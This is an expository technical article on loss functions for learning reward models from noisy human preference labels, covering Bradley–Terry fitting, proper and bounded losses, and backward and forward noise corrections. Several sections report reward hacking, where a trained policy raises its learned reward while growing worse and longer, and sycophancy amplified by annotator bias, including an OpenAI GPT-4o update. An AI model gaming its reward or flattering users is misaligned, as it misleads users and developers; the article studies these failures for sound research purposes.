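# Bounded proper losses and reward learning from noisy preference labels

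## Learning a reward from comparisons with wrong labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a numerical score, to many of these choices, and then train the language model to write responses with high scores. Some of the labels are wrong because annotators lose concentration, misread, or favour a response for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

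How much wrong labels distort the scores depends partly on the loss function, the formula that turns a prediction and a label into a number for training to minimise. Reward models usually use a proper loss, whose expected value (its average over many labels) is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Boundedness is a separate property that limits how high or low the loss can go on a single label.

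### Fitting scores to choices

Much of the present recipe dates from 2017. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked contractors to compare video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward to the answers. They linked rewards to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is still the usual choice for language models. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and z for the reward gap, the score of one response minus that of the other. The model gives the probability that an annotator prefers the first response as

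σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of 1 means a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 2.20 means a probability of 0.90. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other. Adding five points to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so comparisons can identify only relative rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

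Fitting means choosing scores that make the recorded choices probable. If z is now the score of the response the annotator chose minus the score of the other response, the loss for a single pair is the logistic loss, −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. When the chosen response trails by a lot, the loss grows almost one for one with the gap, so a gap of 10 gives a loss of about 10.

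The procedure is ordinary binary classification in which each example is a pair of responses. The label is +1 if the annotator preferred the first response and −1 if the second, and the classifier's output is the reward gap. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer from this view that other classification losses can replace the logistic one. They also infer that the order of a pair carries no information by itself, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both the label and the gap.

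If annotators choose the first response with probability p, the expected loss is p·log(1 + e^(−z)) + (1 − p)·log(1 + e^z). It is lowest when σ(z) = p, or equivalently z = log(p/(1 − p)). With enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted reward gap z therefore approaches the log-odds of the labels in the dataset. If those labels differ systematically from the judgments the developer wanted, the gap is off by the difference in log-odds.

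### Training on the scores

The language model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Reinforcement learning trains it to maximise its average reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, which is usually the model before this stage of training. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A reward gap of 1 multiplies the relative odds of two responses by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

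*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves this formula for the reward. The reward equals β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the scaled log-ratio of the best policy to the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore puts the scaled log-ratio in place of the reward in the logistic loss and trains the policy on the labels, with no separate reward model. Wrong labels harm training through the same loss in both methods, so most results on losses for reward models carry over to DPO.

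The learned reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and training can increase the learned reward while making the policy worse by the developer's intended standard. This is called reward hacking. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, against a learned reward with no cap on its size. The learned reward kept rising, but after one pass through the data, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in only 0.37% of comparisons on a standard benchmark. The answers had also more than doubled in length.

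Wrong labels are one of several causes of reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, stress that strong optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the scores are extrapolations. The reward model could score these responses wrongly even if all its training labels were correct.

### Random errors shrink the reward gap

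Under the Bradley–Terry model, even an ideal annotator sometimes picks the lower-scoring response, and this does not count as an error. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, count a label as an error only if something, such as a distraction or tampering with the data, reverses it after the annotator has formed a preference according to the model.

The simplest assumption is that every label has the same probability of being reversed, called the flip rate ε. *ROPO* (2024) calls this the standard assumption for learning from noisy data, and *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) bases its theory on it, assuming the learner knows ε. Christiano and colleagues used an early version in their 2017 work on robots and Atari games. They assumed that people comparing two clips answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes even when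 one clip is far better. Half of random answers are correct by chance, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

If the true probability of preferring a response is p, equal flips turn it into (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Take p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2. The share of labels in favour of the better response is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the fitted gap drops from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Larger gaps lose proportionally more:

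| True preference | True gap | Observed preference (ε = 0.2) | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |

The observed preference cannot exceed 0.8, and the fitted gap cannot exceed 1.39, however strong the true preference is. The two responses keep their order when ε is below one half, because the observed preference then stays on the same side of one half as the true one. The main effect is that the policy shifts less toward the better response. At β = 1, the true gap of 2.20 would multiply the odds of the better response by 9, but the fitted gap of 1.05 multiplies them by only 2.8. A developer could lower β to compensate, but gaps of different sizes shrink by different proportions, so no single value of β corrects every pair.

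The flips also make the labels inconsistent with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.9, and B to C with probability 0.9. The true score gaps add up to 4.39 between A and C. After flips at ε = 0.2, the labels imply a gap of 1.05 for each neighbouring pair but 1.34 for A against C, where the sum would be 2.09. No assignment of one score per response fits all three comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues give this distortion of the log-odds as their reason for changing the loss. When *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed labels at random, the trained reward models' predicted preferences also moved towards 0.5.

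The flip rate may also depend on the true label. For example, an annotator who tends to click the first response errs more often when the second is better. Shuffling the order of the responses in each pair, and reversing the labels to match, largely removes this problem because it mixes the two error rates into one and leaves the loss unchanged. In an example from Nishimori and colleagues, the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and half the labels on the other 20% are wrong. After shuffling, the flip rate is 10% whichever response is better.

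In their harder motivating case, an annotator always prefers GPT-4's responses to those of an older model, whatever their quality. Shuffling the responses removes any information in their position, but the label still depends on which model wrote each one, and the reward model can pick up on that model's style. Because the errors depend on the source of the text, a single flip rate does not describe them.

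### Systematic errors can reverse it

The term "random error" is best reserved for mistakes whose probability depends only on the true label. A systematic error depends on a feature of the response or its source, such as its length or format. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that errors that vary with content are typical of preference data, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

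Xu and colleagues keep the formula (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) but give each pair its own ε. They estimate it from the lengths of the two responses, how improbable the text is under the language model, and the current reward margin. Annotators may make more mistakes on long answers, for example, because long answers demand more attention. All the features take the same value whichever response comes first, so the method can represent some pairs being harder to judge than others, but not a bias towards the longer answer.

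Difficulty makes the labels noisier, but the better response still gets most of them as long as the pair's flip rate stays below one half. A lean can give the worse response the majority. Suppose that, judging on quality alone, annotators would prefer an answer that corrects the user to one that agrees with the user's mistake 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41. If a liking for agreement lowers that gap by 1, to −0.59, the correcting answer wins only 36% of the time, and the reward model learns to score agreement higher. With equal flips at ε = 0.2 instead, the correcting answer would still win 56% of the time.

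Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that adding annotators averages out errors that are independent and centred on the true preference, but doesn't remove a persistent shift in one direction, even if each annotator works alone. They propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful working conditions cause such a shift. The statistical point applies to any bias that annotators share.

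Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this result for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They assume unlimited data and a reward model with no limits on its form. If the Bradley–Terry model holds for the biased choices, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the annotators' log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive on average. The reward accurately summarises what the annotators chose, so the fitting has not failed.

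Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made it markedly more sycophantic, and began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI had added a reward signal to the training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that such feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift, in combination with other changes. Users rated single responses rather than comparing them, and the account is the company's early assessment rather than a controlled test.

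### Three meanings of "bounded"

Claims that boundedness protects against bad labels or reward hacking are hard to compare, because the word refers to different objects.

The logistic loss is bounded below because it never falls under zero, but it has no upper bound, so a single label that the model confidently contradicts can add an arbitrarily large loss. A lower bound matters for training because, without one, a procedure that minimises the loss can keep reducing it on a few examples indefinitely. Corrections for label noise can remove this bound. Chowdhury and colleagues correct for labels flipped at a known rate by subtracting a multiple of the loss on the opposite label. Since the logistic loss has no upper bound, the corrected loss has no lower bound.

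From here on, a bounded loss means one with both a lower and an upper bound. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), stays between 0 and 1, so a wrong label with a logistic loss of 10 has a sigmoid loss of just under 1. The upper bound limits the influence of any one label, but not the size of the reward. If 74% of labels favour a response, the expected sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.5 at a gap of zero towards 0.26, so minimising this loss alone does not make the gap settle at 1.05, 2.20 or any other value.

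Limiting the reward's range changes the signal that the policy trains on, not the loss used to fit the reward model. Fu and colleagues take a response's score from a trained reward model, subtract the score of a reference response, and pass the result through σ, so that the policy's reward lies between 0 and 1. Because σ is an increasing function, this does not change the ranking of responses to a prompt. An answer that the reward model wrongly puts first stays first, though the policy gains less from pushing its score higher.

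One question is whether knowing the flip rate, or more generally the probability of each observed label given each true label, lets us make the loss proper again, so that its expected value is lowest at the true preference probabilities. A related question is whether the altered loss is still bounded below. A separate question is whether a bound on the loss or the reward limits reward hacking when annotators make systematic errors whose pattern is unknown.

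## What makes a loss proper: theorems for clean labels

Labels are clean when nothing has altered them after the annotators formed their preferences, so that a label favours the first response with exactly the true preference probability p. For one pair of responses, call the label positive if it favours the first response and negative otherwise, and let q be the model's predicted probability of a positive label. A loss then consists of two functions, ℓ₊(q) for a positive label and ℓ₋(q) for a negative one, and the expected loss is

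L(p, q) = p·ℓ₊(q) + (1 − p)·ℓ₋(q).

The loss is proper if L(p, q) ≥ L(p, p) for all p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when q = p.

Some natural losses fail this test. One is the absolute error |label − q|, with labels coded as 1 and 0. If p = 0.7, the honest prediction q = 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, but q = 1 has an expected loss of only 0.30, so training would push the model towards certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the same fault in the linear score, which scores a forecast by the probability (or probability density) it gave to the actual outcome.

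The zero-one loss, which is 1 if the prediction falls on the wrong side of one half and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. At p = 0.7, every prediction above one half has the same expected loss of 0.3. A reward model fitted with this loss could learn which response people prefer but not by how much, which the policy's training depends on.

The study of proper losses began in weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy with first stating the property clearly in 1956. The review also includes a theorem for models with inputs. Provided the model can represent the correct probabilities, a loss is proper if and only if minimising its average over inputs and labels recovers those probabilities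 at every input, for every possible distribution of the data. The theory can therefore consider one pair of responses at a time.

### The Savage representation

For a fixed prediction q, the expected loss L(p, q) is a straight line in the true probability p, with height ℓ₋(q) at p = 0 and ℓ₊(q) at p = 1. Each prediction has its own line, and the lowest achievable expected loss at p is the height of the lowest line there. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is always concave, so its negative, S(p), is convex.

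If the loss is proper, the line for q is the lowest one at p = q. It touches the edge there and lies on or above it everywhere else, which makes it a tangent. Reading off the tangent's height at p = 1 and at p = 0 gives both losses:

ℓ₊(q) = −S(q) − (1 − q)·S′(q)

ℓ₋(q) = −S(q) + q·S′(q)

Here S′ is the slope of S. Conversely, if the two losses are defined by these formulas from any convex S, the loss is proper. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no prediction can have a lower expected loss than q = p. The loss is strictly proper when S has no straight stretches. The zero-one loss is not strictly proper, because its S consists of two straight lines that meet at one half.

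This is the Savage representation, named after Leonard Savage, who published it in 1971 in *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations*. McCarthy had already described proper scores through convex functions in 1956. Savage called one of his formulas "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version for any finite number of classes in a report that became a journal article in 2007. They use scores that a forecaster wants to maximise, so the signs are reversed. Their theorem covers regular losses, which are finite except that they may be +∞ when the model gave probability zero to the label that occurred.

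Developers therefore have a great deal of freedom, because every bounded convex curve on the interval from 0 to 1 yields a proper loss. The two best-known choices are the log loss and the Brier loss:

| | Log loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| S(q) | q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) | −q(1 − q) |
| S′(q) | log(q/(1 − q)) | 2q − 1 |
| Loss on a positive label | −log q | (1 − q)² |
| Loss on a negative label | −log(1 − q) | q² |
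| Excess expected loss | p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) | (p − q)² |

We can check the Brier column by substituting S and S′ into the formula for a positive label. This gives q(1 − q) − (1 − q)(2q − 1), which simplifies to (1 − q)². In the log column, the terms in log(1 − q) cancel and leave −log q, which is the logistic loss on the reward gap when q = σ(z).

### What a wrong prediction costs

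The last row of the table is the expected loss beyond the minimum. For any proper loss it equals

L(p, q) − L(p, p) = S(p) − S(q) − (p − q)·S′(q),

the vertical distance at p between the curve S and its tangent at q. Mathematicians call this quantity a Bregman divergence. It is never negative, but it need not be symmetric in p and q. For the log loss it is the KL divergence from the predicted to the true distribution of labels, and for the Brier loss it is the squared error of the probability.

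In the earlier example, the true preference is 0.9 and flipped labels lead the model to predict 0.74. On clean labels, that prediction has an excess log loss of 0.081 above the unavoidable 0.325, and an excess Brier loss of 0.026 above the unavoidable 0.090.

The two losses differ most near certainty, because the curvature of S determines how fast the excess loss grows. The curvature is a constant 2 for the Brier loss and 1/(q(1 − q)) for the log loss, which is very large near 0 and 1. Suppose a model predicts 0.50 when the true probability is 0.51, and 0.98 when it is 0.99. The excess Brier loss is 0.0001 in both cases. The excess log loss is 0.0002 in the first case and 0.0031 in the second.

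The second error is more serious for a reward model because it shifts the log-odds, and so the reward gap, by 0.70, compared with 0.04 for the first. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, a reward model fitted under the Bradley–Terry model converges to the true reward up to an added constant. The error bound contains a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)), so the guarantee weakens as preferences approach certainty. Unlike the Brier loss, the log loss puts extra weight on these near-certain pairs.

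The choice between strictly proper losses would not matter with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the truth, since all of them are minimized at the same probabilities. Real reward models have limited data and flexibility, so the choice can matter. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper losses can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, similarly conclude that searching for a best loss only makes sense once the set of available models is restricted.

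### Why there is always a floor and only sometimes a ceiling

Properness gives a loss on clean labels a lower bound. If the true probability p of a positive label is 1, the expected loss is ℓ₊(q), and because the loss is proper, q = 1 minimizes it. So ℓ₊(q) is at least ℓ₊(1) for every q, and regularity ensures that ℓ₊(1) is finite. The same reasoning with p = 0 shows that ℓ₋(q) is at least ℓ₋(0). For both the log loss and the Brier loss, these lower bounds are zero.

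The proof relies on the case where one label is certain. Random flips remove that case from the observed labels, so the floor can disappear when a developer corrects a loss for noise.

A proper loss need not have a ceiling. The loss on a positive label is highest at q = 0, where it equals −S(0) − S′(0), and the loss on a negative label is highest at q = 1, where it equals −S(1) + S′(1). A regular proper loss for two classes therefore has a ceiling exactly when S has a finite slope at both ends. For the Brier loss, the slope runs from −1 to 1, and the loss never exceeds 1. The log loss has no ceiling because its slopes at the ends are minus and plus infinity, which Gneiting and Raftery's definition of regularity explicitly allows. If a label is predicted with probability one in a million and then occurs, the log loss is 13.8 and the Brier loss is just under 1.

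So a loss can be both strictly proper and bounded. But the bound does not change which probabilities minimise the expected loss. On the flipped labels of the earlier example, training with either the Brier loss or the log loss pushes the model's prediction towards 0.74.

### The dual representation

The Savage representation describes a loss in terms of predicted probabilities, but a neural network outputs unrestricted numbers. Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama (2021), in *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification*, restate it in terms of such raw outputs. Let v be a list of scores, one for each class, that add up to zero, and let k be the class that occurs. They prove that a regular loss is proper exactly when we can write it as

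loss = −v_k + F(v),

where F is a (closed) convex function and the difference between F(v) and the largest score in v never falls below some finite number. The scores v are the gradient of the convex conjugate of F at the predicted probabilities.

The formula comes from regrouping the terms in Savage's. With several classes, the Savage loss for class k is −v_k, where v is the gradient of S, plus two terms that are the same for every class. Those two terms add up to F(v), where F is the convex conjugate of S. F(v) is the largest value that q·v − S(q) can take over all probability vectors q.

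For a preference pair, the two scores are z/2 and −z/2, so their difference is the reward gap z. The log loss has F(v) = log(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2)). Subtracting z/2 gives the loss on a positive label, log(1 + e^(−z)), which is again the logistic loss. The Brier loss has F(v) = (1 + z²)/4 for z between −1 and 1, and the same subtraction gives (1 − z)²/4.

Earlier work had shown that every proper loss has the form −v_k + F(v), but not which functions F make the loss proper. Convexity alone is not enough. For example, log(e^(z/4) + e^(−z/4)) is convex, but for large z it grows like z/4 while the larger score grows like z/2. The loss on a positive label therefore falls without limit, roughly as −z/4. If p = 0.9, the expected loss has no minimum, and training would keep increasing z. Yoshida and colleagues' condition on F excludes such cases. It amounts to the floor on the loss from the previous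 section, because −v_k + F(v) is never lower than F(v) minus the largest score. With this requirement on F, the theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the loss to be proper.

The dual form is a convex function plus a linear one, so the loss is also convex in the raw outputs. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the training problem is convex in the weights, and every local minimum is global. This guarantee does not hold for a deep network, because its outputs are not linear in its weights.

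The predicted probabilities are the gradient of F, so the developer never has to work out S. For the log loss with several classes, F is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores, and its gradient is the softmax function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. With two classes, the predicted probability q is σ(z) for the log loss and (1 + z)/2 for the Brier loss. Yoshida and colleagues also prove that any scores that minimise the expected loss correspond to valid probabilities. If F has a corner, several probabilities can share the same scores, and the loss may be proper without being strictly proper.

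### Links, and rewards that do not add up

A link function converts a probability into a raw score, and its inverse converts the score back. Bradley–Terry reward models use σ as the inverse link, so the link is the log-odds. Other combinations of a proper loss and a link are possible, and Reid and Williamson call any such combination a proper composite loss. For any single pair, the expected loss is still lowest when the predicted probability equals p.

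Often a developer starts instead from a loss φ(z) on the reward gap, with φ(−z) as the loss for the opposite label. Setting the slope of p·φ(z) + (1 − p)·φ(−z) to zero gives

p = φ′(−z) / (φ′(−z) + φ′(z)).

Reid and Williamson show that this is the only inverse link that makes a differentiable φ proper, except where φ is flat. For the logistic loss, the inverse link is σ(z). For the exponential loss e^(−z), which is common in boosting, it is σ(2z), so the best gap is half the log-odds. For the squared loss (1 − z)², it is (1 + z)/2, so the best gap is 2p − 1.

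In reward learning, unlike ordinary classification, the output for a pair must be the difference between two rewards, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. A proper loss determines the best gap for each pair separately, and its definition does not ensure that these gaps add up.

In the earlier example with three responses, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.9 each. Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds add up, so A beats C with probability 0.988. Under the squared loss, the best reward gaps for the three pairs are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.976. No set of three rewards gives all of these, because the A–C gap must equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.6. If the three pairs are equally common and all gaps must stay between −1 and 1, the average loss is lowest when the A–B and B–C gaps are 0.5 and the A–C gap is 1. The model then predicts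 probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 1, even though the labels are clean and the loss is strictly proper for each pair.

The exponential loss avoids this problem because its best gap is half the log-odds, and halving preserves sums. Its rewards are half as large, so halving β gives the same optimal policy. More generally, if the best gaps must add up for all Bradley–Terry preferences, a continuous link must be a multiple of the log-odds.

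Whether the log-odds are the right link depends on the annotators. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats responses' quality scores as random and shows that the Bradley–Terry model follows if the difference between two scores has a logistic distribution. If the difference were instead normally distributed, with the same spread for every pair, preferences of 0.9 for A over B and for B over C would imply 0.995 for A over C, compared with 0.988 under Bradley–Terry. The log loss would then recover rewards that add up if used with the matching normal link, but not with the logistic link. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) warns that a link chosen in advance may be wrong and proposes learning it from the data as an increasing curve made of straight segments.

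A developer who accepts the Bradley–Terry model and wants a bounded loss can combine the Brier loss with the logistic link, which gives (1 − σ(z))² on a positive label. This restores additivity, but the resulting loss is not convex. No non-constant loss on the log-odds can be both bounded and convex, because the log-odds cover the whole real line and a convex function on the whole line is bounded above only if it is constant.

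| Loss on a positive label | Best gap | Ceiling | Convex in the gap | Gaps add up under Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−z)) | log(p/(1 − p)) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential, e^(−z) | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brier with linear link, (1 − z)²/4, for z from −1 to 1 | 2p − 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brier with logistic link, (1 − σ(z))² | log(p/(1 − p)) | Yes | No | Yes |

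Losing convexity does little harm for a single pair. Reid and Williamson prove that the expected loss of a proper composite loss never rises as you move toward its minimum from either side. But when many pairs share the same model weights, the sum of their losses can have several local minima.

The slope of the loss also becomes very small where the model is confidently wrong. At a gap of 10, the slope for a negative label is nearly 1 under the logistic loss, but only 0.00009 under the Brier loss with a logistic link. A label that contradicts a confident prediction therefore barely changes it, whether the label or the prediction is wrong.

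## Correcting a loss for known label noise: theorems on properness and lower bounds

When labels flip at random with probability ε = 0.2, a strictly proper loss leads the model to predict 0.74 for a true preference of 0.9. A developer who knows the flip rate can change the loss so that its expected value on the noisy labels is lowest at a prediction of 0.9. Two standard corrections achieve this with unlimited data and a flexible model. With limited data they behave very differently, mainly because one of them can make the loss unbounded below.

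### The transition matrix and its inverse

The transition matrix T lists the probability of each observed label given each true label. For equal flips at ε = 0.2 it is:

| | True label positive | True label negative |
|---|---|---|
| Observed label positive | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Observed label negative | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Multiplying T by the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, gives the observed ones, 0.74 and 0.26. Recovering the true probabilities requires a left inverse of T, a matrix R for which RT is the identity matrix. When both labels flip with probability ε, the diagonal entries of R are (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and the off-diagonal entries are −ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2 these are 4/3 and −1/3, and 4/3 × 0.74 − 1/3 × 0.26 = 0.9. At ε = 0.5 the observed labels don't depend on the true ones, so no R exists and no correction can recover the true probabilities.

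*A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) develops the theory for any T that has a left inverse, including cases with more observed labels than true ones. For example, if annotators may also answer "can't tell", T has a third row and many left inverses.

The theory assumes that T is known and the same for every example, as do Yoshida and colleagues. They note that T could in principle vary with the content, but the developer would then have to know a separate matrix for every pair. The theorems therefore deal with random errors. They cannot correct for an annotator's bias toward long answers unless someone has already measured how that bias changes the labels on each pair.

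A loss on the observed labels is T-proper if its expected value is lowest at the true, uncorrupted probabilities. Writing p and q for the true and predicted probabilities of the true labels, and ℓ(q, y) for the loss on the observed label y, the condition is

Σ (Tp)_y · ℓ(q, y) ≥ Σ (Tp)_y · ℓ(p, y) for all p and q,

where the sums run over the observed labels. The loss is strictly T-proper if only q = p gives equality. The ordinary log loss fails the test at ε = 0.2, because its expected value is lowest at Tp.

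### Backward correction

Backward correction replaces the loss on an observed label with a weighted combination of the losses for the possible true labels, and takes the weights from R. If ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the clean losses on a positive and a negative label, the corrected loss on an observed positive label is

[(1 − ε)ℓ₊ − εℓ₋] / (1 − 2ε),

which is (4/3)ℓ₊ − (1/3)ℓ₋ at ε = 0.2. For an observed negative label, ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ change places. Suppose the true label is positive. The average over the flips is then 0.8 × [(4/3)ℓ₊ − (1/3)ℓ₋] + 0.2 × [(4/3)ℓ₋ − (1/3)ℓ₊], and the terms in ℓ₋ cancel to leave ℓ₊. The corrected loss equals the clean loss on average at every prediction, so if the clean loss is proper, the corrected loss is T-proper.

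Natarajan and colleagues introduced this method for two classes in 2013. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), Patrini, Rozza and colleagues extended it to any number of classes and named it backward correction because it goes one step back through the noise process.

The two flip rates can differ. Suppose an annotator wrongly picks the second response 10% of the time when the first is better, and wrongly picks the first 30% of the time when the second is better. The general formula in van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, gives a loss of (0.7ℓ₊ − 0.1ℓ₋)/0.6 on a label for the first response and (0.9ℓ₋ − 0.3ℓ₊)/0.6 on a label for the second. Shuffling the responses in each pair leaves a single flip rate, so preference data doesn't need this refinement.

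For the logistic loss, the correction has a simple form. Let z be the reward gap in favour of the response that the label favours. The clean losses are log(1 + e^(−z)) and log(1 + e^z), and the second is larger than the first by exactly z. The corrected loss is therefore

log(1 + e^(−z)) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

This is the robust DPO (rDPO) loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. They apply it to DPO, where z is the scaled difference of log-ratios, and to separate reward models. At ε = 0.2 the extra term is −z/3. The corrected loss is 13.3 at z = −10, 0.69 at z = 0 and −3.3 at z = 10, and it keeps falling in proportion to z, so it has no lower bound.

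### How a flexible model exploits the missing floor

The expected corrected loss equals the expected clean loss, so it cannot be negative, but the average corrected loss over a finite dataset can be. Suppose each pair has a single label and the reward model is flexible enough to fit any gap to any pair. Setting every gap to 10 in favour of the labelled response gives a training loss of −3.3, and setting every gap to 100 gives −33. Such a model fits the flipped labels as strongly as the correct ones. If the true labels were certain, a fifth of the gaps of 10 would favour the wrong response, giving an average clean loss of about 2, compared with 0.69 for a model that predicted one half for every pair.

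The uncorrected logistic loss also decreases as the model fits the flipped labels, but the decrease quickly becomes negligible. Increasing the gap from 10 to 100 lowers the uncorrected loss by less than 0.0001 and the corrected loss by 30.

Repeated labels on the same pair help. If 74% of the labels on a pair favour the first response, the average corrected loss is log(1 + e^(−z)) + 0.1z, which is lowest at the correct gap of z = 2.20. A minimum exists only if the majority's share is below 1 − ε (here 80%). Five labels per pair are often too few, because with a true preference of 0.9 all five agree 22% of the time, and the loss on that pair is then unbounded below.

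The loss can also fall without limit for a less flexible model that doesn't fit every label. If all gaps grow in proportion, this happens when the total gap on pairs where the model agrees with the label is more than (1 − ε)/ε times the total gap on pairs where it disagrees. At ε = 0.2, the threshold is four times. If the true labels were certain and all gaps were the same size, a model that ranked every pair correctly would be exactly at this threshold, because 80% of the labels would agree with it. If it also fitted even a few flipped labels, the loss would have no lower bound.

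Chowdhury and colleagues present the same feature as an advantage. Their loss pulls the two responses apart with strength σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε). The first term is the ordinary DPO weight, which shrinks as the model comes to agree with the label. The second is constant, so at ε = 0.2 the pull never drops below 1/3. A flipped label pulls the model harder in the wrong direction than under DPO, but most labels are not flipped, so on average the model moves towards the right answer faster. This argument is about the average over flips, and nothing cancels the constant pull on a pair whose only label has flipped.

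Their proof that the trained policy approaches the best one avoids the problem by assuming that the model's scores stay within a fixed range. This bounds z, and so bounds the loss from below, but the error bound grows roughly exponentially with the width of the range. The noise in the loss also grows with the gap. At a true gap of 10 and ε = 0.2, the corrected loss on a pair whose true label agrees with the gap is −3.3 with probability 0.8 and 13.3 with probability 0.2, so its mean is close to zero and its standard deviation is 6.7.

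Label flips therefore increase the amount of data needed even when the correction works. The error bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so keeping it constant takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. The 2018 theory of van Rooyen and Williamson gives at most the same factor for bounded losses, because the correction can enlarge the loss by up to 1/(1 − 2ε). They also derive a lower bound for every learning method, in which n noisy labels are worth no more than (1 − 2ε)n clean ones. By that bound, flips at ε = 0.2 require at least 1.7 times as many labels. They do not know whether the upper or the lower bound is loose.

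### Forward correction

Forward correction leaves the loss alone and changes the prediction. If the model gives probability q to a true positive label, it implies a probability of ε + (1 − 2ε)q for an observed positive label. The developer scores this second number against the observed label. With the log loss and the Bradley–Terry model, the result is

−log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)).

The log loss is proper for the observed labels, so the expected loss is lowest when the implied probability matches the observed one. If ε = 0.2 and the observed probability is 0.74, then 0.2 + 0.6q = 0.74, so q = 0.9. Patrini and colleagues prove the same result for any proper loss with a link function and any invertible T. Christiano and colleagues used a forward correction with ε = 0.05 to allow for random answers.

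The implied probability always lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the loss lies between −log 0.8 = 0.22 and −log 0.2 = 1.61. Forward correction therefore makes the unbounded log loss bounded. Like the Brier loss with a logistic link, the corrected loss is not convex, and its slope is nearly zero where the model confidently predicts the opposite label. At z = −10 the slope has magnitude of about 0.00014, compared with 1.33 for the backward-corrected logistic loss.

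Patrini and colleagues point out that the forward guarantee is weaker than the backward one in one respect. The backward-corrected loss has the same expected value as the clean loss at every prediction, so even a reward model that cannot represent the true preferences has the same best fit on noisy labels as on clean ones. The forward-corrected loss shares only its minimizer with the clean loss, so such a model's best fit may change when the labels are noisy.

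On the other hand, forward correction can handle a wider range of noise. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, observe that annotators may make fewer mistakes on clear cases than on close ones, so the observed probability may not be a linear function of the true one. Forward correction works the same way with any one-to-one function in place of T, as long as the developer knows the function.

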